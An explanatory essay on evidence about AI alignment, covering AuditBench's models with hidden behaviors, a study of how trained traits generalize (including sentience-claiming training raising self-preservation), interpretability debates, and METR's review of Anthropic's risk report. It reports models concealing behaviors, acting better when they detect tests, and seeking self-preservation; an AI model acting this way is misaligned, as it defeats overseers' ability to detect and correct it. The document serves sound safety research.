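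Measuring what access to a network's internals adds requires comparing auditors who have it with auditors who don't. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for this purpose. Each has a hidden behavior, such as a secret loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, that it doesn't disclose when asked. An automated auditor can investigate the same model with different tools. Some only change how the auditor questions the model, while others read or alter the model's activations. A tool is useful if the auditor finds more of the hidden behaviors with it than without it. This is a harder test of inspection than the KataGo analysis, where the mistake to be explained was already known.

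### Predicting the side effects of training

Reading the training data can reveal more than knowing the objective does, but people still have to predict what a model will learn from it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how well anyone can do this. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience. They trained three language models to show more of one trait at a time and measured how the other 23 changed. Another language model scored the models' answers on each trait from 0 to 100.

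In the main experiments, each model trained on 50 example answers that showed the chosen trait. The other traits also shifted, typically by about a quarter as much. Worryingly, training a model to cooperate made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and training it to claim sentience increased its drive for self-preservation. Both effects appeared in all three models.

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting these side effects. The figures are rank correlations between the predicted and actual shifts:

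| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| How similar traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
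| The effect in the opposite direction (from the second trait to the first) | 0.18 |

A squared correlation is a rough measure of how much variation is explained. By this measure, the results of the same training on other models account for about half of the variation in the order of the side effects, and Claude's forecasts account for about an eighth.

Claude could read the definition of every trait, the questions and the scoring instructions, and it knew what kind of training the models would get. But it did not see any results, and it made a single set of forecasts for all three models, so it couldn't predict differences between them. It also had no way to know how each model tends to change after almost any training. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, usually moved back toward how it was before its assistant training, whichever trait the researchers chose. Predicting this general drift worked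 better than Claude's reasoning about the traits.

The side effects also depended on the training method. In a separate set of runs, the researchers used reinforcement learning, with the score for the chosen trait as the reward. The side effects in these runs had a correlation of only 0.42 with those from training on examples. Someone who knew which trait the training was meant to increase would still not know which other traits would change.

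A description of training is therefore a weak basis for predicting behavior that the training doesn't score, even when a strong model makes the prediction. A trial run on another model is a better basis. The figure of 0.71 may be somewhat inflated, since two of the three models belong to the same family. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and caution that larger models, or models with different training, might behave differently.

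The side effects appeared even though the researchers had removed or rewritten questions whose example answers also differed on several unrelated traits. They acknowledge that natural answers still carry hints about many traits, so they can't tell how much of each side effect came from the data and how much from the model. An earlier version of the experiment used three different models to write the example answers, and for two of them, the trained model's traits clearly shifted toward those of the model that wrote its examples. A person who checked only the subject of the answers could easily miss this, just as someone reading examples of insecure code might not expect training on them to cause emergent misalignment.

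### The case against relying on interpretability

Some people doubt that AI safety needs *interpretability*, which is research that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Engineers brought AI to its present abilities by trying things and keeping what worked, with almost no theory of how networks generalize, and the same approach might be enough to make AI safe. The history of Go programs supports this view, because opponents trained through play found every major weakness and inspection of the network found none.

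Other skeptics think large networks can't be understood deeply. They argue that the knowledge in a Go program may have no short explanation, and that a language model's knowledge is unlikely to be simpler. They think researchers would do better to work on policy and on safeguards that limit what an AI system can do.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer the argument from trial and error. Early engineers made good progress by tinkering. But as they pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safe designs came to depend on thermodynamics. Their reply to those who think understanding is impossible is that researchers have already found meaningful structure inside large language models. They concede, though, that the degree of understanding that safety requires may well be unattainable.

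The history of the steam engine partly supports both sides. Theory did become necessary, but engineers had time to develop it because each explosion was local and they could learn from the wreckage. How much AI developers can rely on trial and error depends on whether their early failures will also be small enough to learn from.

The Go evidence also doesn't cover models that behave differently when tested, where inspection would matter most. KataGo plays the same way whether or not it is being tested, so playing against it can reveal its real weaknesses. A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, but evidence from inside the network might.

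### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These limits affect decisions about current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. *Misalignment* here means a tendency to act against what the developers intend. Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments:

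| Basis for the argument | How Anthropic rates hidden misalignment on this basis |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce bad behavior | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Its assessment of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

The argument from the models' own training is an inference from training to behavior, and Anthropic gives it one of the two weaker ratings. Several moderate arguments can together make a strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. For example, if the models can tell when someone is testing them, the record of earlier models and the current assessment could both look better than they should. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its case.

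In October, reviewers from METR examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

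They also judged that the evidence fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These judgments are compatible. A person can be fairly sure that a weak chess player won't beat a grandmaster without knowing whether the player is trying to win. But as the models become more capable, we will be less able to rely on their limited ability and will have to rely more on evidence about what they pursue.

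Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, not on their own tests of the models. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review or removed passages from it. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training improved the models' behavior in general or only taught them to do well on those tests. Details of the training could help outsiders judge this by showing how closely the training tasks resembled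 the tests.

### Matching the evidence to the prediction

Examining an agent's weights adds little to a prediction that it will usually succeed at a familiar task, because its past results are more direct evidence. The weights do help predict its exact next move, but only by letting someone run a copy of the agent, which doesn't require understanding the weights.

Examining the weights or training data can help test a claim about an agent's worst-case behavior by suggesting where a newly trained opponent should look for weaknesses. But finding nothing suspicious among millions of numbers is only weak evidence that no weakness exists.

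The training data are most useful for predicting what an agent will pursue in new situations, because they show which features never varied. Anyone looking through the CoinRun levels could have noticed that the coin was always at the far right and thought to test the agent with the coin elsewhere. For side effects that nobody can guess from the data, running the same training on another model is a better guide than a description of the training.

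Evidence from inside the network would be most valuable when an agent might recognize tests and change its behavior, but any method for obtaining that evidence first needs to have worked on models whose hidden behavior the researchers already know.
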